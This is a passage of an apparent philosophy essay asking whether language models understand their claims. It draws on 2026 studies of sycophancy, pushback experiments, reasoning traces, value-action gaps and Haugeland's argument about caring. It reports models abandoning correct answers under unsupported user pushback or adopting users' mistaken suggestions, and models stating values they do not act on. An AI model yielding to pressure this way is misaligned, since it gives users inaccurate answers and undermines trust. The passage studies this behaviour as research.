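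However, a model may hold firm without responding to reasons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggested answers to four models and varied the supposed source of the suggestions. In half of the questions, the model's own answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
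|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better if we consider only the user's suggestions. But it was also much less likely to defer to an expert or a textbook, even when it needed correcting.

Shapira and colleagues found little sign that this kind of deference, called *sycophancy*, is an attempt to please the user, which is the usual explanation. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference to how often they followed the user's mistakes. The models also followed a source more often when its stated record was better. They seem to treat what people tell them as evidence and give the user's unsupported word too much weight. This is a flawed version of a legitimate practice, since Anna too may repeat Ben's claim on his authority.

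Reducing a model's deference to users may also make it less likely to accept sound corrections. In two small open models, researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported this deference. The models then deferred to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) supports the view that models respond to what looks like evidence. Wrong suggestions about probability problems lowered models' performance by 34% when they came with a justification taken from a good model's mistaken answer, and by 11% and 7% with two other kinds of suggestion. Giving way to a bad argument is a mistake Ben might make too, but giving way to a challenge that offers no argument is harder to excuse. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong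 ones.

### When the working decides the answer

At least one model corrects itself under pressure by redoing the sum. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. In each, the model had given an answer, a user added one line of pushback, and the model answered again. They also ran a matching control with the pushback deleted, which matters because models sometimes change their answers even without it.

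Some of the questions were arithmetical. A short program repeatedly updates two numbers, and the model must say whether one of them ends up above some limit. Here is an invented example, much easier than the real ones:

1. x starts at 2 and y at 3. In each round, the program adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. Is x above 15 after three rounds?
2. The model has answered "yes". The user says that he is fairly confident the answer is "no".
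3. The model writes out the rounds. x becomes 5, then 9, then 14.
4. Since 14 isn't above 15, the model withdraws its answer.

If the model had correctly said "no" and the user had pressed for "yes", the same working would have given it a reason to keep its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much like this. It showed its working in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% of them under four of the six polite kinds of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern. It changed its answer 98% of the time when it replied to the same pushback without visible working, and overall it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

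The working might still have no influence if something else had already settled the answer, so Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with texts they had prepared. Pushback raised the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer by 4 to 6 points when the text contained the full correct working, and by 17 to 32 points when it contained only the final number and the verdict. A text with a mistake planted in one round also made the model less likely to drop the wrong answer when the user merely disputed it. Even then, the model corrected the faulty working in 57% and 38% of its replies to the two lines of pushback tested, while it abandoned the correct working in only 6% and 4%.

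This is good evidence that written working can affect what a model later claims, and that the model can often distinguish good working from bad. But the effect is fragile. On new problems, the researchers couldn't confirm that correct working protects a correct answer. On moral questions, a text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the protection that a real argument did. Much of an argument's effect may therefore come from its length and tone.

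Gemma's button game is a cruder test. When Schmied and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it tried about 65% of the ten buttons, compared with 25% when it didn't. The written reasoning may have made this difference only by letting the model do more computation.

In programming, a claim about a fault can guide action because it implies where the repair should go. Suppose an agent says that a program crashes on an empty list because it divides by the length of the list. The agent then adds a check for empty lists, and the program stops crashing. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes agents that replace their own earlier runs with corrected ones before they finish. But the same internal state could produce both the statement and the repair, without the statement guiding the repair. An experimenter could test this by inserting a false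 statement into the agent's notes, such as that the fault lies in how the program rounds numbers. If the agent changed the rounding, it would be following the statement. If it instead checked the rounding, found nothing wrong and withdrew the statement, it would be doing something more like what Ben did when the cup turned out to be a leaf.

### One conversation about AI companions

Withdrawing a claim may require more than giving a different answer next time. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, published in a York University journal, looks for this in a single conversation with Claude Sonnet from November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies show that these companions make people more withdrawn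 and harm their mental health.

The model agreed that this would conflict with what it had said. It added that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone should revise a view without taking responsibility for revising its own.

One conversation is weak evidence, because the same prompts might have produced a clear withdrawal on another day, and a newer model might respond differently. The model's caution also seems reasonable. Muhammad hadn't shown it a study, so "if" was the right word, and a product can comfort some lonely people while making most users worse off.

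Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that others can later hold a human speaker to her words, whereas nothing binds Claude to its own. But if this is the real difference, the experiment wasn't needed to find it, because no reply from the model could have passed.

### Not giving a damn

Even a model that passed every test so far might seem to miss the point of its claims. This is the force of Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn, which reaches further than Almotahari's argument about care for the hearer. It can be set out like this:

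1. To understand a claim, one must grasp why it matters whether the claim is true.
2. Only a being for whom things can go well or badly can grasp why anything matters.
3. Nothing can go well or badly for a language model.
4. So a language model doesn't understand any claim.

The first premise is plausible for "This mushroom is poisonous" but less so for "π is a transcendental number", which people can understand without seeing why it matters to anyone. The second premise is harder to assess. A vet sees why it matters that a plant is poisonous to horses, although the plant may do her no harm. A defender of Haugeland can say she sees this because she knows what it is to fall ill and to lose something she loves. That may be how she learned it, but we would still need a reason to think nobody could learn it another way, such as from the enormous amount people have written about illness and loss.

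The opposing view, that a claim matters in the sense understanding requires if it guides what one does, needs a stricter condition. The entry "toxic" in the warehouse database guides where the crates go, but the database understands nothing. The same claim must also lead to different actions depending on one's other claims and aims. For example, an agent that says the port is blocked should order early if the shop must never run out, and order nothing if the shop is closing next month. A system that did this across many claims and aims would be using each claim much as Ben uses his, even if someone else had chosen its aims.

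Good decisions don't require having something at stake. The two comparison programs had nothing at stake, yet one did better on average than every model, and the other did better than two of the four. A defender of Haugeland may be right that a shopkeeper with her own savings at risk would have noticed that goods behind a blocked port can't be sold, but the models' empty shelves don't show that stakes are necessary. Good decisions don't guarantee understanding either, since the fixed rule had no view about the port.

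### People who don't do what they say

Economists have long known that people's stated preferences often differ from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models, and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps between the values that six models stated and the actions they favoured. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the way researchers ask questions affects such gaps. These gaps are little evidence of whether a model understands the values it states, since a politician who praises thrift and spends lavishly can still know what thrift is.

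A smoker who calls cigarettes deadly understands what he says, even though he keeps smoking. So if understanding a claim requires that it guide the speaker's actions, it need not guide all of them. The smoker's claim still guides how he behaves around his children, and addiction explains why he hasn't quit.

Gemma's failure looks different, because nothing like a craving explains why it pressed a familiar button after working out that it should press an untried one. If a person did this repeatedly, with no temptation and no slip of the hand, we would suspect that she hadn't understood the instructions. So human inconsistency excuses some of the models' failures, but not all. It matters whether the claim still guides the speaker in other situations and whether she can recognise the lapse when someone points it out. An experimenter could show Claude Sonnet 5 its record of the blocked port,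 ask what went wrong, and then run a similar scenario to see whether its answer changed its orders.

The smoker is a problem for the standard based on stakes, because having a great deal to lose doesn't make the claim guide what the smoker does. A more awkward case is someone so depressed that for weeks she doesn't care what happens to her or to anyone else. If a friend tells her that the mushrooms in the fridge are poisonous, she still understands him. A defender of Haugeland can reply that her life is going badly even if she doesn't care. But then she differs from the model in having an interest that she currently ignores, and it is hard to see how that could help her understand a remark about mushrooms. The defender might do better to say that she understands because she used to care. That makes caring part of how she came to understand, but leaves open whether something could come to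 understand without it.
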